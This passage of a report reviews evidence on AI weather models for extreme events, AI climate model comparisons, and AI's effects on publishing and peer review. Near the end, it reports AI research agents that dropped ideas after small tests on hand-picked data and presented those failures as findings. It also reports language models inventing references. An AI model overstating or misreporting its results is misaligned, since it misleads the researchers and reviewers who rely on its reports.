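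The second score isn't neutral either, because it penalises false alarms more than misses. If a forecast is one degree below the record and the temperature ends up one degree above it, the score for the miss is 1. If the forecast is one degree above the record and the temperature ends up one degree below it, the score for the false alarm is 3. This weighting favours cautious AI models and would be a poor choice for a service that considers a missed heatwave worse than an unnecessary warning.

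A third method corrects each model's forecasts and then scores the resulting probabilities. It measures how much information a forecast contains, whether or not the model tends to exaggerate. By this measure, Biegert and colleagues no longer found a consistent winner in October. A related calculation showed that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and that their scores differed mainly because some forecasts needed more correction than others. The AI models predicted too few records of every kind. HRES predicted too many heat records and about the right number of cold and wind records, though often in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

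Biegert and colleagues' earlier study, from June, used the same method and found a clearer advantage for AI. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extreme temperature, wind, pressure and rain in 2020 in most settings. However, that study used a coarser grid, which partly smooths out local peaks. Both studies are also limited because the researchers fitted the correction to the same data they used to score the forecasts. A weather service has to correct a forecast before it knows the outcome, so the method shows what a model could achieve under ideal conditions.

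Together these studies resolve much of the dispute. A single AI forecast is unreliable as a yes-or-no warning of record weather, so Zhang's caution against relying on one is justified. But AI forecasts don't necessarily contain less information about coming extremes, and for heat, ensembles seem to make use of that information. Nobody has fully explained why HRES also did better in Zhang's tests of precision and recall, and the different years, grids and corrections allow several explanations. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing AI ensembles itself.

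How developers build an ensemble also affects how well it forecasts. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) turned three AI models designed for single forecasts into ensembles by running each one 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. These ensembles did worse than both the IFS ensemble and the AI ensemble that ECMWF trained to produce probabilities. The three converted ensembles were better at extreme temperatures than at extreme rain.

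### Wind, storms and unprecedented weather

The evidence for AI is weakest for record wind. In the October comparison, the AI models predicted at most a tenth of wind records, while HRES predicted 38%. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, which varies smoothly from place to place and provides many records to count. It is still unknown whether AI ensembles would close the gap for wind, as they did for heat.

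*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by researchers at the insurer AXA, compared AI ensemble forecasts of tropical cyclones with those of the IFS ensemble. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the team could score. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, which the IFS ensemble forecast more accurately. An emergency manager might therefore use FGN to decide which stretch of coast to evacuate and the IFS ensemble to judge how strong the shelters must be.

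Chalumeau and colleagues scored only storms that occurred, so their results don't show how often each model forecasts a storm that never forms. The peak winds in the reference data are also uncertain. Cyclone winds are too weak in ERA5 itself, so a model trained on it learns from storms milder than the real ones.

"Record-breaking" in all these studies covers a lot of unremarkable weather. An unusually mild hour in March counts if it beats every value for that place and month in the 39-year archive, even by a tenth of a degree. The 2021 heatwave in western North America, by contrast, broke Canada's national record by 4.6 degrees. Zhang found that AI errors grow with the margin by which a record is broken, which suggests that good results on ordinary records may not carry over to such extreme cases. These cases are also too few for reliable statistics. The data used to build the models may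 also have included some of the records. Biegert and colleagues point out that Aurora's training data included 2018 to 2020, and that developers adjusted GraphCast on data from after 2017.

Gavin Schmidt argues in *AI and climate modeling update* (2026) that AI weather models are likely to perform poorly in truly new conditions because they learn correlations and not physics. Weather usually changes little from one day to the next, so a model learns to rely on persistence. If the ocean suddenly became warmer, a physics-based model would warm the air above it, but an AI model might not. Comparisons of AI climate models support his argument, since these models respond to a uniformly warmer ocean in very different and mostly unreliable ways. The argument applies more strongly to climate projections than to five-day forecasts, which seldom involve such a sharp break with the past.

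Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* reports the same explanation. If it is right, an event that is new to Dubai may still resemble storms in the model's training data, and the hard cases are those without a precedent anywhere.

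Researchers can test this by removing certain extreme events from the training data, training the model again, and checking whether it can still predict them. Wessel and colleagues recommend such experiments. In one discouraging earlier result, the AI model FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included strong ones. A weather service could ask a developer for a second version of its model, trained without the European heatwave of 2003 and the North American one of 2021, and run both versions from the days before each event. The developer would also have to remove similar heatwaves in other regions, or the model could learn from those. This would be expensive, but a service that buys forecasts from a company has few other ways to find out how the model might behave in an unprecedented disaster.

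### Dependence on physics-based models and observations

AI weather models that outperform a physics-based model usually still depend on one for training data and starting conditions. ERA5, the usual training data, comes from an older version of the IFS, and developers often then adjust their models using ECMWF's newer analyses. In Wessel and colleagues' main comparison, every AI forecast also started from an ECMWF analysis. Each new analysis requires a new IFS forecast and measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. If ECMWF stopped running the IFS, these AI models would have no up-to-date analysis to start from within hours.

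Some newer AI models forecast directly from observations and skip the analysis. They could make a service less dependent on physics-based models, but not on the public networks that collect those observations.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should fund both physics-based and AI models and run them in parallel. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. Wessel's results weaken this argument for heat, but services need physics-based models to produce analyses, whichever forecasts score better. Developers may need them even more in future, because one way to prepare AI models for unprecedented weather is to train them on extremes simulated by physics-based models.

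Physics-based models also provide a more independent check on an AI forecast than a second AI model does. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had learned the same biases from the same data. Agreement between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather is therefore weaker evidence for a forecast than it appears. Agreement with HRES, a physics-based model, is stronger evidence, although a mistake in the starting conditions can cause errors in both kinds of model.

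The strongest cost argument for AI models is that they may make long physics-based runs unnecessary. A service could run its physics-based model only for the few hours of forecast that an analysis requires, and use AI for the following ten days. This would preserve the starting conditions and save much of the computing. It would also remove the physics-based forecasts used for comparison on days two to ten, and the staff who know how the physics-based model behaves at that range might move on. A service would first need evidence that AI ensembles can forecast wind, rain and storms as well as they seem to forecast heat.

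Cuts to observations affect both kinds of model. In March 2025, the US National Weather Service, part of NOAA, suspended weather-balloon launches at Omaha and Rapid City and reduced them from two a day to one at six other sites because it lacked staff. The service said that the changes were temporary and that it was still meeting its core mission. The White House then proposed cutting NOAA's 2026 budget by about a quarter and closing its research office, but Congress rejected most of the cut.

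The weather service may be right that forecasts remained good enough, since satellites and aircraft supply much of the same information. It can measure any loss of accuracy by rerunning past forecasts without the balloon data and scoring them against the originals. Comparing its AI model with its physics-based one would not reveal the loss, because both would start from the same poorer analysis and could worsen by the same amount. With fewer balloons, forecasters would also have fewer upper-air measurements for scoring either model.

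## Model comparisons: AI climate models and climate assessments

Nobody can yet check a projection of the 2080s against measurements the way a weather service checks a forecast, and waiting would only partly show whether the projection was right. A projection estimates the climate that would follow if emissions took a certain path, and actual emissions will probably match none of the paths that modellers used. Climate also consists of statistics, such as how many days a year exceed 35 degrees in Madrid, which take decades of weather to measure.

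The historical record is of limited help. Beucler and colleagues point out that it contains only one response to slow changes such as the rise in greenhouse gases, and that several influences on the climate changed together. A model trained on this record can fit it well and still attribute warming to the wrong cause.

Researchers therefore test AI climate models indirectly. They check whether a model reproduces past climate, conserves energy and water, agrees with other models, and performs well under conditions left out of its training data. A model can pass any of these tests and still be wrong. It may have memorised the past climate, share an error with the models it agrees with, or have been tested on conditions that closely resemble its training data.

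### How AIMIP works

The largest comparison of AI climate models so far is the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), whose first results Henn and colleagues published in May 2026. Six groups submitted eight models. Google and the ArchesWeather team each entered two. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), NVIDIA, the University of Maryland, and the University of Washington with NVIDIA entered one each. The organisers copied the design from a comparison of physics-based models that began in 1989:

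1. Each group trains its model on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2014.
2. The group then simulates the atmosphere from October 1978 to December 2024, five times, varying the starting conditions or another source of randomness. The organisers supply the observed sea surface temperature and sea ice for every month, and the model works out the atmosphere above.
3. The organisers compare the results with ERA5, and treat 2015 to 2024 as the out-of-sample test. They look at averages, trends, the response to El Niño and day-to-day variability.
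4. The groups repeat the simulation with the sea surface 2 and then 4 degrees warmer everywhere.

Supplying the sea temperature makes the task much easier. The sea covers most of the planet and the air just above it stays close to its temperature, so a model gets much of the global average temperature from its inputs. It has to predict how the atmosphere responds to an El Niño, but not the El Niño itself. The models had not been trained on the atmosphere of the test decade, 2015 to 2024, but they were given that decade's warmer sea temperatures.

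### Why the organisers barred carbon dioxide

The amount of carbon dioxide in the air has risen every year since 1979, so a model that receives it as an input can infer the year. For example, about 365 parts per million corresponds to 1997 or 1998, when there was a very strong El Niño. The model can then memorize what happened in those years instead of learning what caused it. Henn and colleagues excluded carbon dioxide and all other human influences on radiation from the inputs because earlier models had overfitted in this way.

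In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026), Ai2's own researchers report that an earlier version of their model, ACE2, which took carbon dioxide as an input, reproduced the historical warming well. But when researchers held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level in a related version, the model did not warm at the expected rate. Physics-based models do warm in a similar experiment, because a warmer sea heats and moistens the air that then blows over land. ACE2 had apparently got much of the trend right for the wrong reason, yet it would have scored well if compared only with past temperatures.

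The ban makes the models less useful for policy advice. A model without carbon dioxide as an input can't directly estimate what happens if emissions fall, because someone first has to calculate separately how warm the sea would become. Beucler and colleagues argue that a credible climate model must take each influence as an explicit input, so that users can vary one and hold the others fixed. The AIMIP organisers hope to relax the ban once they have a training method that prevents the shortcut.

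### Results for the past

Most of the AI models matched ERA5's average climate more closely than the one physics-based model in the comparison, GFDL-CM4 from the US agency NOAA. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the AI models learned from ERA5, while the developers of GFDL-CM4 did not tune it to ERA5. The only available GFDL-CM4 run ended in 2014, so the comparison has no physics-based model for 2015 to 2024, the decade not covered by the AI models' training data.

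Given the sea temperatures, the AI models reproduced El Niño's effects on air temperature and rainfall well, in most cases with slightly smaller errors than GFDL-CM4. Their day-to-day variability was typically 2 to 10% too low, except for rainfall, which most of them made too variable in wet regions.

Warming trends were harder to reproduce. Most models underestimated them at least slightly, even in the training years, and some did so by a wide margin in the test decade. The temperature errors in the table come from *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026), and the last column summarises maps by Henn and colleagues. The table omits the coarser of Google's two models, which shares its core with the other.

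| AI model | Average error over land, 1979–2014 (°C) | Average error over land, 2015–2024 (°C) | Land response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD (Google) | +0.07 | −0.08 | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather | +0.14 | −0.07 | Warms, but no more than the sea |
| ArchesWeatherGen | +0.16 | −0.18 | Warms, but no more than the sea |
| DLESyM (Washington and NVIDIA) | −0.19 | −0.40 | Warms more than the sea |
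| ACE2.1-ERA5 (Ai2) | +0.09 | −0.60 | Cools |
| cBottle (NVIDIA) | +0.09 | −0.65 | Cools |
| MD-1.5 (Maryland) | −0.47 | −1.15 | Cools |

Every model was colder relative to ERA5 in the test decade than in the training years. ACE2.1 and cBottle had errors below a tenth of a degree up to 2014 but were more than half a degree too cold afterwards. A buyer who saw only the results up to 2014 would have had no warning of this. DLESyM had some advantage because its developers trained it on data up to June 2016, which includes the first 18 months of the test period.

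In these averages, warm errors in one region can cancel cold errors in another, and ten years are too few to measure a trend well. The AI models also mostly failed to reproduce ERA5's changes in tropical rainfall, but those changes don't fully match the rainfall observations either.

### A warmer sea

For the runs with a warmer sea, Henn and colleagues could compare the results only with physical expectations. Air over the sea should warm by about as much as the water. Land should warm more, partly because drier ground loses less heat through evaporation. GFDL-CM4 behaved this way, and NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM came fairly close. The two ArchesWeather models did not show the extra warming over land. ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 warmed too little over the sea and cooled over land, which Henn and colleagues call implausible. The rainfall responses varied about as much, though most of the models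 that simulate rainfall predicted more of it in the tropical rain belts, as GFDL-CM4 did.

The cooling over land may be partly due to how developers fill in maps of sea surface temperature, which have no values on land. In cBottle, MD-1.5 and the ArchesWeather models, they used a constant that stayed the same when the sea was made warmer, so these models received a warmer sea next to unchanged land. But ACE2.1 cooled over land even though it needs no such filling, and the ArchesWeather models did not cool there even though they use it. Henn and colleagues conclude that the design of the models must also matter.

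Henn and colleagues accept that the 4-degree test may reveal little about how useful a model is near today's climate, and an official planning for 2035 needs projections only a small step beyond the training data. However, the three models that cooled over land in the test also had the largest cold errors in 2015 to 2024, when the step was small. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, but the test seems to have magnified a fault that was already visible.

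Yermakov and colleagues tried to fix Ai2's model by hiding up to 20 of its 44 inputs at random during training, so that it would not depend on any single one. In a newer version of the model, this reduced the error in the warming trend for the test decade from −0.28 to −0.18 degrees per decade. The model still warms too slowly, and its estimate of the total water in the atmosphere got worse. Ai2 now knows how its model did on 2015 to 2024 and is redesigning it in response, as other groups presumably will. The more often developers do this, the less a good score on that decade indicates how well a model will perform in unseen conditions. The organisers could add new years as they pass, or keep a set of simulated climates hidden from developers.

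### Who ran the comparison

Many of the people who wrote the AIMIP paper also build the models it compares. Brian Henn, the lead author, trained one of the models, ACE2.1, and ran the evaluation of all eight. There is little sign that he favoured his own model, since the paper lists ACE2.1 among the worst on warming trends and on the response to a warmer sea. A less obvious risk is that builders choose tests they expect their models to do well on.

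Anyone can check the results, because the groups published their code and the organisers put the complete output online. Landsberg and colleagues, a Boston University team that shares no authors with the AIMIP paper, have already used the output to study a question that Henn and colleagues largely left aside. Their work is independent of the groups that built the models, but it also uses ERA5 as the reference.

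### How uncertain the models are

People who plan reservoirs or power grids need the range of possible climates as well as the average. They usually take it from the spread of an ensemble. Landsberg and colleagues divide that spread into three parts:

total variance = variance between runs of the same model + variance between the averages of different models + variance over time of the overall average

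The first part represents the natural chaos of the atmosphere. The second measures how far the models disagree, and the third is mostly the seasons. The team compared five AIMIP models with five physics-based models, after subtracting each model's long-term average at every place. For monthly temperature over land, the first two parts were:

| Ensemble | Between runs of the same model (°C²) | Between models (°C²) |
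|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, 1979–2014 | 2.84 | 2.18 |
| AI, 1979–2014 | 2.37 | 0.73 |
| AI, sea 2 degrees warmer | 2.60 | 1.42 |

The AI models' results differ from one another only a third as much as those of the physics-based models. A planner would be wrong to take this agreement as grounds for confidence, because the AI models all learned the same seasons from the same reanalysis. When the sea was 2 degrees warmer, the differences between their results roughly doubled, although the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates just overlap. The real increase may be larger, because subtracting each model's average probably removes much of the difference in how far the land would warm.

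The team also checked the ensemble's spread against ERA5. For each ERA5 value, they calculated the share of the ensemble's values that lay below it. These shares fall evenly between 0 and 1 if the spread is right, but cluster near 0 and 1 if the ensemble is too narrow, because ERA5 values then often lie at or beyond the edges of its range. The AI ensemble was somewhat too narrow for temperature, while the physics-based ensemble was too wide, by a larger margin. The AI models did better partly because they were trained on ERA5, but they were still too narrow in the test decade.

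Which error matters more depends on the decision. An ensemble that is too wide may lead a city to pay for a larger reservoir than it needs, while one that is too narrow may leave it without water. The hottest 1% of months were over 1 degree hotter in the physics-based ensemble than in the AI one. The physics-based range was already too wide, so this gap doesn't show that the AI models were a full degree too cool. The team attributes 86% of the gap to stronger seasons and other responses to the supplied sea temperatures in the physics-based models.

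The comparison left out cBottle and MD-1.5, partly because runs of the same model varied far too little, with a variance of about 0.9. An institution that used either model would get a much narrower range than the table shows.

### A test under conditions of 6,000 years ago

A less demanding out-of-sample test uses the climate of six thousand years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently across the seasons but temperatures were not far outside the modern range. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained an AI ocean model on a physics-based simulation of the pre-industrial climate. They then gave it the winds, heat and sunlight from a simulation of the older period and checked whether its ocean changed in the same way as the ocean in that simulation.

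In any region, at most 0.01% of the older period's temperature and salinity values lay outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with rising carbon dioxide. A model that fails on the older period would be very unlikely to work in a much warmer world. However, the reference data come from another model, not the real ocean.

The AI model reproduced shifts in the seasons and much of the change near the surface in the tropics. In the upper 1,000 metres, its pattern of warming and cooling correlated with the reference at 0.44 to 0.67 in the Pacific, depending on which saved version the researchers used, but at only 0.03 to 0.38 in the Atlantic. The changes were also too weak, at about three fifths of the true size in the Pacific and a third in the Indian Ocean, and the model missed the slow cooling of deeper water. In parts of the Southern Ocean, a simple linear formula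 that calculated the ocean's response directly from the winds and heat matched the pattern just as well, though its changes were weaker still. The AI model could therefore have achieved some of its success without learning how the ocean works.

Developers save a model many times during training and usually keep the version with the lowest average squared error on data from the familiar climate. The most useful finding for a buyer is that this error didn't reliably predict how well a version responded to the older climate in Subel and Zanna's tests. If versions with smaller errors consistently responded better, the rank correlation between error and skill would be strongly negative. Across four training runs, it ranged from +0.1 to +0.9 in the Pacific and from −0.5 to +0.7 in the Atlantic. In two of the runs, longer training eliminated nearly all skill in the Atlantic. The researchers noticed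 this decline only by looking at the older climate, and they reported results from earlier versions. Choosing versions this way is reasonable for a diagnosis, but a developer facing an unknown future climate couldn't do it.

### From climate models to official figures

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports governments use in climate negotiations, already depends on fast substitutes for large models. For its sixth assessment, published in 2021 and 2022, the IPCC had to estimate the warming from more than 1,200 emission scenarios. Running a full physics-based model for each would have taken far too long, so it used simple climate emulators, mainly one called MAGICC, which calculate global temperature in seconds from a small set of equations.

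Unlike AI models of the AIMIP kind, these emulators represent the role of carbon dioxide with an equation that a reviewer can read. In a classic version, the extra heating in watts per square metre is 5.35 × ln(C/C₀), where C is the new concentration and C₀ the old one. Doubling the concentration therefore adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. A trained model has no such equation to inspect, so a reviewer has to infer from experiments how it responds to carbon dioxide, as researchers did with ACE2.

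As in AIMIP, developers did much of the testing. They compared their emulators in a joint project, and IPCC authors then checked whether the emulators reproduced the IPCC's assessed warming. That assessment drew on large models, observed warming, evidence from ancient climates and studies of individual processes. It put the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at a likely 2.5 to 4 degrees. The newest physics-based models ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees, but the IPCC had enough other evidence to discount some of them. An AI climate model could be checked the same way only if it could simulate a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the AIMIP versions can't do on their own.

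Official national projections also combine physics with statistics. For Britain's 2018 projections, the Met Office used a statistical emulator to estimate the results of model versions that it had no time to run. The Environment Agency bases its allowances for future river flows on these projections, so a fitted statistical model already influences the height of flood defences. However, physics-based simulations supply the climate's response to greenhouse gases.

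AI climate models of the AIMIP type don't yet appear to have such a role. Landsberg and colleagues describe their "potential integration into research and operational pipelines" as still to come. Most also lack parts that an official projection needs. To project climate from emissions, a model must calculate how much carbon the land and sea absorb. Beucler and colleagues note that most AI climate models represent fewer processes than established physics-based ones. The grid cells in AIMIP are about 100 kilometres wide, so a town would need another model to estimate local rainfall from the results.

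The best argument for using AI climate models is that they could simulate thousands of years with relatively little computing power. A planner needs that many to estimate the worst drought in 1,000 years, and physics-based models can seldom provide them. But more simulated years only give a more precise estimate of the model's own statistics. If its hot months are too mild, 10,000 years of simulation will give a very precise estimate of extreme heat that is still too low. A government could limit this risk by running a physics-based model for a small part of the same period and comparing the extremes before it uses the larger set.

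The IPCC's text needs checking as well as its numbers. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. A language model that shortened a paragraph might change "is likely to increase" to "will increase", the same loss of uncertainty as in the school breakfast briefing. Somebody would probably notice this change in the summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. The chapters behind it are much longer and don't get line-by-line approval, although experts and governments comment on the drafts. The first volume of the sixth assessment drew more than 78,000 comments. Rules on how authors may use AI should therefore cover shortening and rewording, as the Deloitte case also suggests.

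## Publication data: AI-written research and the capacity of peer review

The IPCC assesses published research and seldom redoes it, and an official who cites a journal article usually assumes that reviewers have checked it. That check was weak before ChatGPT. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same submissions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) notes that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS doesn't ask its reviewers to verify every line, and the growth in submissions has made it harder to find reviewers who know the subject.

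### More papers, and less to judge them by

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025). The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). To detect AI text, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. If the wording of a later abstract was close enough to the rewrites, they counted its author as an AI user from then on.

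After they started using AI, these authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not. The increase was largest, at 43 to 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably save the most time by using AI to write in English.

The study doesn't establish that AI caused the increase. It counts authors as AI users from the first paper the detector flags, so they tend to enter the AI group just when they are writing a lot. The detector also can't identify which co-author used AI, and it misses people who edit the output heavily. Every version of the analysis showed an increase, but its size varied with the detection method and threshold.

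The team also found that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 for preprints without signs of AI, but a worse chance for AI-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. An editor or official can therefore no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work, though this doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

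Other large studies show mixed results. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* summarises a *Nature* study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences, in which users of AI tools published three times as many papers while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cited more books and newer, less famous work, so individual researchers may read more widely even as their fields concentrate on fewer questions. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined vocabulary, terminology and the overall map of research in about 2.5 million full texts up to 2025, and found that the systemic effect was still limited. Output could still have risen, since authors could be writing more papers of much the same kind.

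### Invented references that passed review

Two large audits of the literature have looked for fabricated citations. *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), examined 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. Software compared the title of each reference that had a PubMed number with the record for that number. A language model removed mismatches that looked like formatting errors, and the software searched four databases for the remaining titles. The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

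Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. Databases always lack some real works, so the team measured the share of titles it could not find before language models spread and counted only the later increase as invented references. By August 2025, the increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The team estimates that these archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

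For PubMed Central, which both teams studied, the two estimates are far apart:

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References searched | Only those with a PubMed number (77%) | All that appeared to be academic works |
| What counts as invented | A title found in none of four databases | The rise in unmatched titles since late 2022 |
| Known error | 9% of flagged references were not inventions; number missed unknown | Cannot say whether a particular reference is invented |
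| Invented references per 10,000 papers | 51 (last quarter of 2025) | About 1,400 (August 2025) |

The 1,400 figure comes from multiplying the 0.27% by 51, the average number of references per paper in Zhao's sample. Topaz's count is almost certainly too low, because an invented work has no PubMed number of its own and the audit could find it only if a person or program had attached another paper's number. Zhao's estimate could be too high, because anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would also raise it. But invented references were more common in fields and papers with more signs of AI writing, which supports the team's explanation. Both teams also date the sharpest rise to around mid-2024.

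Reviewers at selective conferences also miss invented references. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 invented citations from 53 papers, about 1% of those NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at the main language-technology conferences of 2024 and 2025. About half of these papers were from the most recent conference.

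Checking by hand gives more reliable but smaller numbers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on teaching computing, inspected 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as invented. At that rate, a journal that rejected every paper with a suspicious reference would mostly be rejecting papers for typing errors and obscure sources. At the largest conference in the study, the number of confirmed inventions rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

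Most affected papers have only one or two invented references, so the problem isn't confined to a few wholly fake papers. With so few in each paper, the invented references are harder to notice, and many of the papers may be sound.

### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers use language models as well. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on real reviews from 2021 and others generated by a DeepSeek model. It classified 20% of a sample of ICLR's 2025 reviews as AI-generated, and 12% of those at the journal *Nature Communications*. It flagged only 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews from 2022, so it seldom mistakes purely human writing for AI. Their reported perfect score is less informative because they measured it on the training data.

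Detectors have more trouble with reviews that a person wrote and an AI polished. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Pangram Labs' detector classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, while the other classified 5%. Nobody knows the true share. The detectors were closer on how many reviews showed no AI involvement, 44% and 34%, so their results differ mainly on how much the AI contributed.

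Some conferences allow reviewers to polish their reviews with AI but not to have it write their judgements. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that Pangram's detector wrongly classified about 3% of AI-polished reviews as fully AI-generated. At a conference with 10,000 AI-polished reviews, that would mean wrongly accusing about 300 reviewers of breaking the rules.

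### What arXiv, journals and conferences have done

ArXiv doesn't peer review papers, but its moderators reject unsuitable ones with the help of automated screening. In August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderation therefore removes some invented references, although that is not its purpose. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% still got through. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere. The moderation data end before that change, so they don't measure its effect.

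Journals also catch few invented references. Zhao's team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85% of the invented references were still there. When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers it identified, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Taylor & Francis told the site that it sends papers back to their authors if some references are doubtful, and usually rejects papers if more than a small share are. PLOS was still exploring system-wide screening.

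Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings, but he would retract a paper like one in his audit in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be invented. His approach is fairer to authors, but it requires someone to read each paper and decide what its references support.

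A study by He and Bu in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, cited by Zhao and colleagues, concluded that journals' AI policies had failed to curb the surge in AI-assisted writing.

*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) documents the rules on AI use that ICLR and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, issued for 2026. The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, before review because of substantial AI use. The organisers ran Pangram's detector on short stretches of each paper and rejected papers in which it flagged a large majority of the stretches. They also considered authors' declarations and patterns of submission. This saves reviewers' time, but it screens for AI writing rather than error, so it could reject a careful paper that a researcher dictated to a language model and would pass a worthless one in the author's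 own words.

### Two research projects by AI agents

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could do the research itself, which detectors of AI-written text don't measure. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to notice when a model that works with tables is given data that no longer resemble its training data.

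Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

The original researchers then gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own. But the agents abandoned those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and presented the failures as findings. In the second project, the agent tried a few possible warning signals, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

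Two cases can show that current agents are able to do all the engineering for a research paper without producing a worthwhile answer, but they can't establish a success rate. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team were already sceptical of rapid AI self-improvement, and they released the reviews and many of the logs so that others could judge. A rerun of the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, which makes it less likely that one model or its software was to blame. However, the rerun didn't test a third question, and developers have released stronger models since.

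The agents reported their negative results, and their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. A person trying to lengthen a publication list could still submit such papers. Conference decisions are inconsistent enough that someone who submitted twenty might get one accepted, and they would not have to mention the other nineteen.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics has a different problem, because the AI results may well be important. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

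About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated math manuscripts come with a proof in the Lean proof assistant, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and says that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

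Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals. A sign error invalidated an argument in one paper, and two others relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

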